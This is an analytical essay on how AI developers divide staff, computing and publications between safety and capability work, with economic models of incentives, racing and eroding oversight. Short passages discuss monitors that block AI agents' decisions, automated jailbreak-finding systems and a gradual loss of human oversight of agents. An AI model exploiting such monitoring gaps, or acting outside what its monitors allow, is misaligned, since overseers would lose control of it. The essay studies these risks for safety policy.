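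Recent proposals mostly choose strict rules for what counts as safety work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how outsiders could check that a developer had slowed its capability research. They count computing as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic used a milder rule for its own figures, counting computing that advanced both equally as capability work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A project that helps safety a lot and capabilities a little would presumably count as safety work under Anthropic's rule but as capability work under Dean and Larsen's, so their rule would produce a lower safety share for the same projects.

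A strict rule suits Dean and Larsen's purpose, because a developer that had promised to slow down could otherwise continue capability research under another name. It is less suited to studying risks that fail slowly. For example, a tool that helps employees understand code written by AI agents would protect against a gradual loss of oversight, but the strict rule counts it as capability work because it would also help them find bugs and ship products sooner. A developer could therefore do substantial work on loss of oversight, almost none of which would be counted in its published safety share.

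Publishing the safety share also gives people a reason to relabel projects. Dean and Larsen list the misclassification of capability computing among the attacks that worry them most, and note that it can happen without deliberate deception. A research manager who knows the company wants a higher safety number might describe a borderline project by its safety benefits. They propose that companies log every computing job with details such as its owner, code and data, have AI systems and people classify the jobs, and publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects so that others can judge the labels. An outside auditor would check the result. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the possible error would be about as large as the safety share Anthropic reported.

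### Counting publications

Research output is easier to observe than staff numbers because companies publish lists of it. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used Google's Gemini Flash 3 model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's results to show how the safety share changed over time.

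Anthropic's share clearly fell over the years, which surprised Finke, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. The companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the data don't support a firm ranking. Finke was still comfortable concluding that Anthropic's reputation for safety mostly dates from around 2023, and that a new comparison of output might put it level with OpenAI.

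That conclusion goes too far. A reader soon pointed out that Anthropic publishes much of its safety research only on a separate alignment blog, which the study had not searched. An apparent decline could therefore mean only that Anthropic had moved its safety posts to that blog. Finke accepted the point and planned a second version. Finke had also suggested that the teams behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had simply begun to publish more.

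A commenter raised another objection that is harder to address, arguing that leading developers rarely publish research that would help others build better models but are often willing to publish safety work. Finke replied that successful capability results would surely appear after six months or so, but the commenter disagreed. If the commenter is right, publication lists make every company look more focused on safety than it is. Suppose a developer publishes 20 safety papers and 20 capability papers and keeps 60 other capability results secret. Safety would then make up half of its published results but only a fifth of its total. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its Gemini models. Those papers lower the safety share of its publications but don't reflect how it divides its work on language models.

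The method has some weaknesses even where the lists are complete. A short blog post counts as much as a paper that took ten people a year, as Finke acknowledges. Titles are weak evidence for dual-purpose work, because a paper on training models to follow instructions could have a title that stresses either safety or capability. Rounding also adds error. Ten titles that each have a 40% chance of being about safety should count as about four safety papers, but after rounding they count as none. With only 59 posts from OpenAI over ten years, a few such cases could change the trend.

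### Anthropic's week of computing

As a measure, computing has an advantage over people and papers because machines keep records of it. In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying it included the last because computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

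About 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026 went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). This percentage is its safety compute share. The figure is Anthropic's own, but in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company promises to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, who will monitor such figures with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

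Anthropic also gave a figure of 12%, and press accounts disagree on what it measures. Soni and Infobae both report that safety work used 12% of the computing for research that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports instead that AI-driven research used 12% of all research computing, in which case the figure would not measure safety work. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that 6 to 12% of computing went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research.

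The first reading is almost certainly right. Soni and Infobae state it in reports from the day of the announcement and the day after. Ghaffary's range fits it, since a share that depends on the type of research could be 6% overall and 12% for the part that AI carries out. The EconoTimes article came five weeks later, and the other reports don't support it. However, Ghaffary's phrase "safety monitoring" is too narrow, because alignment and interpretability research involve much more than monitoring models as they run.

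AI-driven research at Anthropic was about twice as heavily weighted towards safety as its research overall. If AI-driven research used a quarter of the total computing (an assumption), only 4% of the rest went to safety. One likely explanation is that the biggest training runs use a great deal of computing and are still directed by people. Excluding those runs would raise safety's share of the remaining computing, even if agents had no particular tendency to work on safety.

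The size of training runs also makes 6% a poor guide to staffing. Infobae reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research tends to need less computing than training large frontier models. Someone studying a model's internal computations might use a few dozen chips for a day, whereas a training run can fill a data centre for weeks. Anthropic could therefore have well over 6% of its researchers on safety. The 6% could also be a large sum. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and if we guess that half went to research, 6% of that half would be about $300 million.

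The safety share also depends on which computing is counted. Dean and Larsen give an invented disclosure in which a developer uses 64% of its computing for capability research, 4% for other research, 4% for filters that check for misuse and 19% for serving customers, with the rest idle or feeding customer use back into training. Other research is 4% of all computing but 5.9% of research computing. Counting the misuse filters as safety work too would double the safety share of all computing to 8%. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research computing, so it presumably leaves out the filters that run on customers' requests, which are safety work by most definitions.

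A single week is also a small sample. If safety uses 6 of 100 units of computing and a training run using 40 units ends, leaving those chips idle for a week, safety's share rises to 10% without any additional safety work. The July snapshot also came before Anthropic discovered its own security incidents later that month and before it paused some training. The company says it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on slowing down. Repeated measurements by the same method would be much more useful than the first, because a fall from 6% to 3% over two years would be hard to explain by the timing of one training run.

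### Agents as uncounted labour

Soni reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. That is between five and six agents for every employee the company had at the end of September. The agents are not equivalent to 30,000 engineers, since many probably work on small pieces of larger tasks and some will fail at them. But headcounts describe a shrinking part of the work because they leave the agents out.

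Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from essentially nothing in February. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, still under human supervision. In about 90% of the work, Claude at least did large pieces under close human direction. Claude models also wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Volume of code is a crude measure of useful output, and the company published these numbers while selling shares. Still, the amount of work an engineer does has clearly changed since 2024,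 and a count of staff doesn't capture that change.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey of the company's researchers in which the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. Taken literally, this means a team of 60 with agents is worth as much to its members as a team of 100 without them. People often misjudge trades they will never have to make, so the figure is a better measure of how much researchers like their agents than of output. Still, it is enough to show that two teams of equal size can differ a great deal in what they can do.

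Headcount may misstate the balance between safety and capability work, because agents may speed up one more than the other. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching runs and 25% of those that involved writing certain infrastructure code, so their value depends heavily on the type of work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that automation will speed up capability progress more than safety progress. Suppose a developer has 60 safety researchers and 540 capability researchers, and agents multiply the output of the first group by 1.3 and of the second by 2. Safety staff are still 10% of the researchers, but safety work has dropped to 6.7% of the output. If agents turned out to be better at safety research, safety's share of the output would rise instead, and headcount would not show that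 either.

The acceleration measured so far is in capabilities. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes the evaluation group METR, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI doing AI research. Even at the low end, safety work at a developer whose safety headcount kept pace with its other staff would have fallen behind capabilities unless that work sped up too.

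Automated systems have sometimes taken on safety work that people did. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a way to find jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that could match the combined work of all its bug-bounty participants, several hundred people. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties on its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic judged the comparison itself. A crawler that counts safety staff can include a bug-bounty participant but doesn't count the system that now does the work of hundreds of them.

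Agents also create safety work for people. In August, Anthropic's monitors screened more than a billion of the agents' decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Spending five minutes reviewing each block would take nearly 1,800 hours, a month of full-time work for about 11 people, though Anthropic may well handle most of them automatically. A gradual loss of oversight could not be detected from the number of blocks, because it would happen among the decisions the monitors allowed, as employees read less and less of what the agents had done.

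OpenAI has published a measure that avoids some of these difficulties by counting human effort directly. Its researchers' documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The rise came from new hires and from researchers who switched from other work, and growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident in July. Workweeks are better evidence about priorities than job titles, but the 77% figure has no starting level, so it doesn't show safety's share of the work or whether that share rose. Starting from 10% of workweeks in January, for example, safety's share would have risen to 11.6% if the other areas together grew by half, and fallen to 9% if they doubled.

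The table lists the measures, and its last column shows whether each is likely to overstate or understate how much of a developer's effort goes into safety.

| Measure | What it counts | Who produced it | Date | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety headcount: 373 of more than 11,000, or about 3.4% | People at four developers whom a web crawl linked to safety work | Glass.ai, for Olson | March 2026 | Probably too low, because vague job titles hide safety staff; fellows and bug-bounty participants push it up |
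| Safety share of publications | Blog posts and papers whose titles a language model classed as safety | Finke | 2026, covering 2016 to 2025 | Too high where capability research stays secret; too low for Anthropic, because the study missed its alignment blog |
| Safety compute share: about 6% | Anthropic's research computing used for safety | Anthropic | July 13–20, 2026 | Too low as a guide to effort, because dual-purpose work counts as capability and safety research needs less computing; one week could err either way |
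| Safety share of AI-driven research computing: 12% | The same, within research that AI carried out | Anthropic | July 13–20, 2026 | Too high as a guide to all research, since the overall share is half as large |
| Growth in safety and alignment workweeks: 77% | Documented human research time at OpenAI | OpenAI | January to September 2026 | Too favourable if read as a growing share, because other work grew too |
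| AI agents at work: about 30,000 | Agents doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform | Anthropic | August 2026 | Too high if read as extra staff; gives no split between safety and capability |

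## Why incentives favour work with quick, visible results

By most public counts, AI developers give safety a small share of their staff and computing power. That share may be the right size, but there are reasons to expect it to be smaller than the public would choose, and smallest for risks that fail slowly, even at a company where everyone takes those risks seriously.

### One worker and two tasks

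Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has two tasks when the employer can measure the results of only one. Their main example was merit pay for teachers. Opponents feared that teachers would focus on raising test scores in basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer chooses to put effort t₁ into launch work (task 1) and effort t₂ into checking whether colleagues still understand the code that AI agents write (task 2). These efforts bring the employer a benefit B(t₁, t₂) and cost the engineer C(t₁, t₂) in fatigue and lost leisure, expressed in money. The employer sees only a noisy measure of launch work, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is a random error, and pays a wage of α₁x + β, which is a salary of β plus a bonus of α₁ per unit of x. Because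 the engineer dislikes risk, a bonus based on a noisy measure also imposes a cost of ½rα₁²σ₁², where r is the strength of that dislike and σ₁² is the variance of ε. The employer looks for the bonus that maximises their combined gain, B − C − ½rα₁²σ₁².

The engineer adds launch work until a little more would cost them exactly α₁. They add oversight work until a little more would cost them anything at all, since it earns nothing. If launch work leaves them more tired, they reach that point sooner, and each extra unit of launch effort removes C₁₂/C₂₂ units of oversight. The employer's best bonus is therefore:

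α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α₁ | Bonus per unit of measured launch work |
| B₁, B₂ | Value to the employer of a little more effort on launches and on oversight |
| C₁₁, C₂₂ | How fast the engineer's cost of extra effort on each task rises as they do more of that task |
| C₁₂ | How much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other |
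| r | The engineer's aversion to risk |
| σ₁² | Variance of the error in measuring launch work |

The numerator of the bonus formula is the value of more launch work minus the value of the oversight it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus further when the measure is noisy or the engineer is cautious.

With B₁ = B₂ = 1, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and rσ₁² = 1, the best bonus is 0.5 if the tasks don't interfere with each other (C₁₂ = 0). If they do interfere, with C₁₂ = 0.5, the best bonus drops to 0.29. An employer who still pays 0.5 gets 0.67 more units of launch work and 0.33 fewer units of oversight than with no bonus. If oversight is worth twice as much as launch work, the best bonus is zero. At three times the value, a bonus of 0.5 loses the employer oversight worth 1 in exchange for launch work worth 0.67.

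A bonus for launches shifts effort most when an engineer finds an hour on either task equally tiring. Any bonus, however small, then moves all of their effort to launches. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a related result for a building contractor whose customer can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. This works because people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and, within that amount, will follow instructions about which task to do.

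The model is about pay and best fits piece rates and commissions. At an AI developer, promotion, praise and next year's posts would have to take the place of the bonus. The paper's evidence also comes from other industries. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when they found it hard to measure each person's sales. Fast-food franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while the managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no incentive pay.

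### When the result fails

Some assumptions, such as a wage that rises in a straight line with measured results, are there to simplify the mathematics. The important ones are that the employer cannot measure oversight at all and that C₁₂ is positive. If the employer could measure oversight even roughly, it could reward it too. If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, as when an engineer learns a product's weaknesses by building it, so a launch bonus also increases oversight. This is probably the best theoretical argument for embedding safety staff in product teams.

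Caring about safety for its own sake only partly protects oversight from launch bonuses. Suppose the engineer gets a fixed amount of satisfaction from every hour of oversight. They will do more of it to begin with, but a launch bonus still reduces it by the same number of hours, because C₁₂/C₂₂ hasn't changed. The bonus stops reducing oversight only if the engineer refuses to let it drop below a certain level, however tired they are. C₂₂ is then very large, so C₁₂/C₂₂ is close to zero, and the employer can reward launches as if they were the only task.

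The employer can also change how tasks are divided between workers. In an extension with two identical workers and many small tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that each task should have one person responsible for it. If the two workers put in different amounts of effort, one should take all the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other all those that are easiest to monitor. The employer can then reward the second worker strongly without drawing effort away from the hard-to-monitor tasks. This favours a separate oversight team, but the result depends on the employer being able to group tasks freely. Someone who trains a model can always trade care for speed, so the employer can't assign care and speed to different people.

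They also show that employers should place the tightest limits on how people use their time where performance is hardest to measure. For instance, a developer could forbid its oversight team from taking on launch work. Reserving a share of staff for safety work rests on similar reasoning.

A separate safety team protects its members' time but not its headcount. An executive dividing ten new posts between safety and capability teams faces much the same incentives as an engineer choosing between the two kinds of work, because the board can see a late launch but not how well the staff understand their own models.

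### What a safety post is worth to the person who decides

Suppose that executive tries to value the posts. What counts for the executive may be far from what counts for the public. A simple way to write it is:

private value = risk reduction × loss × share of the loss borne by the firm × discount factor × chance that the decision-maker gets the credit

To discount a loss that would occur T years from now, a firm multiplies it by 1/(1 + d)ᵀ, where d is the yearly discount rate. In a hypothetical case, more safety staff would reduce the chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point. The loss would come in eight years, and the firm would bear a tenth of it.

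| Factor | Size | Value so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction × loss | 1 percentage point of $10 billion | $100 million |
| Share borne by the firm | 10% | $10 million |
| Discount factor | 0.404 (12% a year for eight years) | $4.0 million |
| Chance of credit | 0.3 | $1.2 million |

The last figure is the part of the benefit, in today's money, for which the executive can expect recognition, not money they receive. If the public discounts the future at 3% a year, its $100 million is worth $79 million today, about 65 times the executive's figure. Spending $2.7 million a year on pay for ten safety staff would look like a waste to this executive even if they achieved the whole reduction in a single year.

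If a launch earns $20 million within three months, all of it goes to the firm, and the executive has a 0.8 chance of getting credit, then by the same formula the launch is worth about $16 million to the executive, or 13 times as much as the safety posts.

For slow-failing risks, diffuse harm lowers the firm's share of the loss, delay lowers the discount factor, and weak attribution lowers the chance of credit. In this example, the private value would be ten times as high if the firm bore the whole loss, 3.3 times as high if credit were certain, or 2.2 times as high if the loss came after one year instead of eight. The firm's share also shrinks when the loss is very large, because a firm worth $1 trillion can bear at most a tenth of a $10 trillion loss.

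Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic describes safety work in its prospectus as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and acknowledges that it must divide limited funds between computing, expensive talent and safety. Computing is especially easy to reassign. In a filing quoted in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic calls its computing "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity.

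In Gan's model, extra computing for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. It assumes an initial 75% chance of catastrophe during a period of very fast AI progress. Moving computing from customers to safety research, mostly early in that period, cuts the chance to 51%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received in the period. These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. But a product manager would notice the lost services immediately, while a prevented disaster would be hard to see.

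### Why experience corrects mistakes slowly

An executive who undervalues safety posts might learn their value from results, but this takes a very long time when failures are rare. Suppose adequate staffing keeps the yearly chance of a serious failure at 2%, and understaffing doubles it to 4%. A well-staffed developer then has a 94% chance of getting through three years without a failure (0.98³), and an understaffed one has an 88% chance (0.96³). Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that a developer was understaffed would still put it at 48% after three years without a failure.

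Of 100 executives who cut their safety teams, 88 would therefore have saved on salaries and seen no failure after three years. This is one way companies enter a capability trap, a cycle in which cutting prevention raises output now and causes problems later. The other 12 would have had a failure, but about six of them would have had one even without the cuts. Even an honest inquiry at one of these 12 companies might not establish whether the cuts were to blame.

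Pooling the records of many developers helps less than one might hope. To tell two yearly failure rates p₁ and p₂ apart, a study needs roughly this many organisation-years in each group:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices. The study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power), and it uses a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. For risks of 2% and 4%, the study would need about 1,140 organisation-years in each group, which would take 114 years with ten developers per group. That assumes the risk stays the same throughout, which is hardly plausible when models change every few months.

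Service outages are much easier to learn from. If understaffing raised the chance of an outage in a given week from 20% to 40%, the same formula gives about 80 weeks of data at each staffing level. A single company could collect that in about three years, and an engineer looking at the logs would probably notice the effect much sooner. A slow-failing risk could also become easier to manage if it had a warning sign that really did precede the harm. If that sign appeared each year in 20% of well-staffed organisations and 40% of understaffed ones, detecting the difference would take only about 80 organisation-years of data from each group.

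### Harm spread over many users

Some harm may happen every week and still be hard to connect with a staffing decision. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These categories overlap, so the percentages cannot be added to get a total.

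ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The smallest rate, 0.07%, comes to roughly 560,000 people a week, a figure City AM's *ChatGPT* also gives, and 0.15% comes to about 1.2 million. These figures count people who show signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. OpenAI calls such conversations extremely rare and hard to measure, and warns that small changes in method could change the numbers considerably. It compares measuring them to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

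Many of these users would have been in distress anyway, and some may have turned to a chatbot because of it. Suppose, for illustration, that using ChatGPT raised the number of people with signs of psychosis or mania by 5%. About 27,000 of the 560,000 would then be unwell because of it, but any one person would have only about a 5% chance of being among them. With only these statistics, a court that asked whether ChatGPT had more likely than not caused the illness would have to reject all 560,000 claims. Unlike air pollution, chatbots can leave records of conversations that make an individual case much stronger.

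OpenAI did assign people to the problem, and more than 170 clinicians helped with the update. The company estimated that the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. In automated tests on difficult mental health conversations, the new version of GPT-5 scored 92% for compliance with the desired behaviour, up from 27%. So diffuse harm can attract staff once a company can measure it. But the compliance score measures what the model writes, and even the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. The score doesn't measure whether users were better off months later, and a team that was given staff for raising it would have little reason to find out.

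### Competition between developers

Competition further discourages developers from staffing safety work, because a developer that moves people away from capability work may lose its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple formal model of this. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

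If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to its risk of disaster, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at:

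s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en

With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity brings two teams to full safety, but five would still choose only 0.4. A higher μ also helps, because skill then matters more to who wins and skimping on safety gives less of an advantage.

All of this happens even though a disaster would leave the teams with nothing. But the model is very simplified. It has a single race with one winner, and each team chooses its level of safety only once, while a real developer can fall behind this year and catch up the next.

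Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the contest between developers from the effect of each developer bearing only part of the danger it creates. In the baseline, three racing developers complete a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common limit on capability research would lengthen it to 69 months. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference in the probability of catastrophe between these two cases, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, and bearing only part of the danger accounts for the rest. These figures depend heavily on the set-up, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half of their computing into capability research.

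In Gan's model, if every racing developer had to put 25% of its computing into safety, five times the baseline, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. Under the common limit on capability research, it would be 4.1%. Part of this result comes from the model's assumptions that half of the baseline safety learning needs no dedicated computing and that adding more has diminishing returns. Still, if the result is even roughly right, doubling a safety team while the company keeps its pace would reduce risk less than one might expect from the added staff.

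Experimental evidence is more limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had chosen it, and they tended to choose it when they were behind. The second finding is less certain because its statistical significance depended on which variables the model included. The players weren't running companies and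 risked only their own rewards, so the study provides no evidence about harm to others.

### When rivals hold back

Even in theory, profit-maximising firms do not always race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two such firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the firms get ahead of safety research, they face a growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). At intermediate levels, racing and holding back are both equilibria, and at high levels only holding back is.

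Their formulas apply, for example, to two tied firms whose profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, while safety research advances at half of full speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research would reduce that growth by five percentage points, so it would be more profitable for both than racing if racing carried an effective disaster risk of more than 5% a year. This does not show that each firm would keep to the slower pace, which is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their unreleased models can do.

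The models seem to conflict on whether knowing rivals' capability makes a race more dangerous. It does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows both teams' capabilities. This is probably because the teams choose only once, so they can use what they know only to decide how much safety to give up. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) keep watching each other, so each can expect the other to respond if it speeds up. This is more realistic for AI developers, because they release models repeatedly. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, they race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium, but with high trust racing becomes unlikely.

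Such self-restraint depends on firms recognising the danger. The firms in these models know the hazard exactly, but real firms could not tell a yearly failure rate of 2% from one of 4% soon enough for the knowledge to be useful. A developer might therefore hold back over a danger that its tests can demonstrate, such as an AI system that breaks into networks, but keep racing while its staff gradually lose track of how their systems work.

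### Reasons to staff safety anyway

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Liability raises the firm's share of the loss. If that share rose from 10% to 40% in the earlier example, the safety posts would be worth $4.8 million to the executive, more than their annual cost of $2.7 million. Developers take the prospect of liability seriously. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company's filing for its share sale warns that it could be sued over harm caused by its models and may not have adequate insurance. Thin insurance, if anything, strengthens the incentive to invest in safety, because the company would pay more of the damages itself.

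But somebody has to discover a harm and trace its cause before they can sue. California's case against OpenAI concerns an attack that was discovered within days. If a company's staff slowly lose their understanding of its models, it may be years before anyone is harmed, and by then the people who made the staffing decisions may have left.

Reputation is a similarly limited incentive for safety, because developers partly share it with their rivals. Anthropic told investors that failure to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared damage gives developers a reason to support common safety rules, but it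 also means that a careful company is harmed by its rivals' accidents, while much of the benefit of its own care goes to them.

Customers may be a stronger influence for some risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He has an interest in the claim, but it is plausible, since a bank that lets an agent work on its accounts will care whether the agent follows instructions. The bank will reward work on faults it can see in the product. But it cannot easily check whether the developer's researchers still understand how the next model was trained, and it has no immediate reason to pay for that understanding.

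The most serious objection to the private-value calculation is that people also weigh benefits they can't take credit for. If the executive gives the $100 million public benefit even 5% of the weight they give their own benefit, that adds $5 million to a private value of $1.2 million, enough to justify the ten posts. The private value of slow-failing safety work is so small that even modest concern for the public can outweigh it. A developer that recruits people who want to reduce the danger, and gives some of them power over staffing, could therefore behave quite differently from what the formula predicts.

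Such people may still choose capability work if they believe their company has to stay ahead to do any good. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing, thezvi finds that Anthropic will not slow development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. thezvi also concludes that the founders will control the company for a long time. An executive there who cares a great deal about the public could give the ten posts to the launch, reasoning that a weaker Anthropic would leave the frontier to less careful developers.

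## How control work wears away without anyone noticing

Suppose the executive gives the ten posts to the launch and moves half of the existing oversight team to it too. Probably nothing goes wrong that year. The team's tools still run, its procedures are recent, and the people who stay remember how everything works. The benefits of preventive work last for a while after a company stops doing it, so a cut looks harmless at first. Researchers and accident investigators have studied what happens next in factories, refineries and the US space programme, and offer several explanations for why the people in charge notice so late.

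### The capability trap

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on a decade of research into companies that tried to improve how they worked, including more than a dozen detailed case studies. Repenning and Sterman use "capability" to mean how much usable output an organisation gets from an hour of work, not what an AI model can do. They treat it as a stock that grows with maintenance, training and improvement, and shrinks as machines wear out and procedures become outdated. It shrinks faster where products and staff change often, so an AI developer that releases a new model every few months should expect to lose it quickly.

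A manager whose team misses its target can ask for longer hours, which raises output immediately but only while the long hours last. The manager can also have the team improve the process. That raises the output of every later hour, but the benefit takes months for a simple machine and can take several years for something as complicated as product development. When people have no more hours to give, they find time by cutting corners. A supervisor postpones maintenance, or a programmer leaves code undocumented. Capability doesn't drop immediately, so for a while the supervisor produces more and spends less.

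Postponed maintenance eventually causes breakdowns, and people make time to fix them by postponing more maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the reinvestment loop. It can also work in a company's favour, when fewer breakdowns leave more time to prevent the next ones, but in most of the organisations they studied it worked against them and led to the capability trap. Getting out is hard because output has to fall first. Staff must shut down machines that still work to maintain them, while breakdowns from earlier neglect continue. A manager who sees costs rise and output drop may well decide that the maintenance programme has failed.

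### A small model of the loss

Some invented numbers show how slowly this can happen. Let the quality of an oversight team's controls start at 100. Each year it loses 10% of its value as models change and people leave, and each unit of preventive work adds one point back:

quality next year = 0.9 × quality this year + preventive work

Suppose ten people do ten units of work a year, which keeps quality at 100. If the company halves that work, quality falls to 95 after one year and about 80 after five. The company immediately starts saving $1.35 million a year, assuming the same cost per post as in the earlier examples. If it goes back to ten units after year five, quality is still only about 88 at year ten.

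The early decline is also hard to measure. An audit whose score could be wrong by ten points would not confirm the drop until the third year, and by then the company would have saved about $4 million.

This version leaves out the reinvestment loop, and without the loop the cut is not obviously a mistake. To return to 100 by year ten, the company would have to do about 13 units of work a year instead of ten, or 15 extra units in total. The cut had already saved 25 units, so a company that had no accident in the meantime would still save about ten units overall.

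Now suppose that every missing point of quality creates faults, and that dealing with them takes 0.15 units of the team's time away from prevention.

| Year | Preventive work budgeted in that year | Quality without the loop | Quality with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| 3 | 5 | 86 | 84 |
| 5 | 5 | 80 | 72 |
| 7 | 10 | 83 | 70 |
| 10 | 10 | 88 | 65 |

With the loop, quality keeps falling even after the company restores the full budget. At year five, the 28 points of lost quality take up about four of the ten units. That leaves about six for prevention, but holding quality at 72 takes seven. With three extra units a year on top of the original ten, the team would need almost 13 years to get back to 100.

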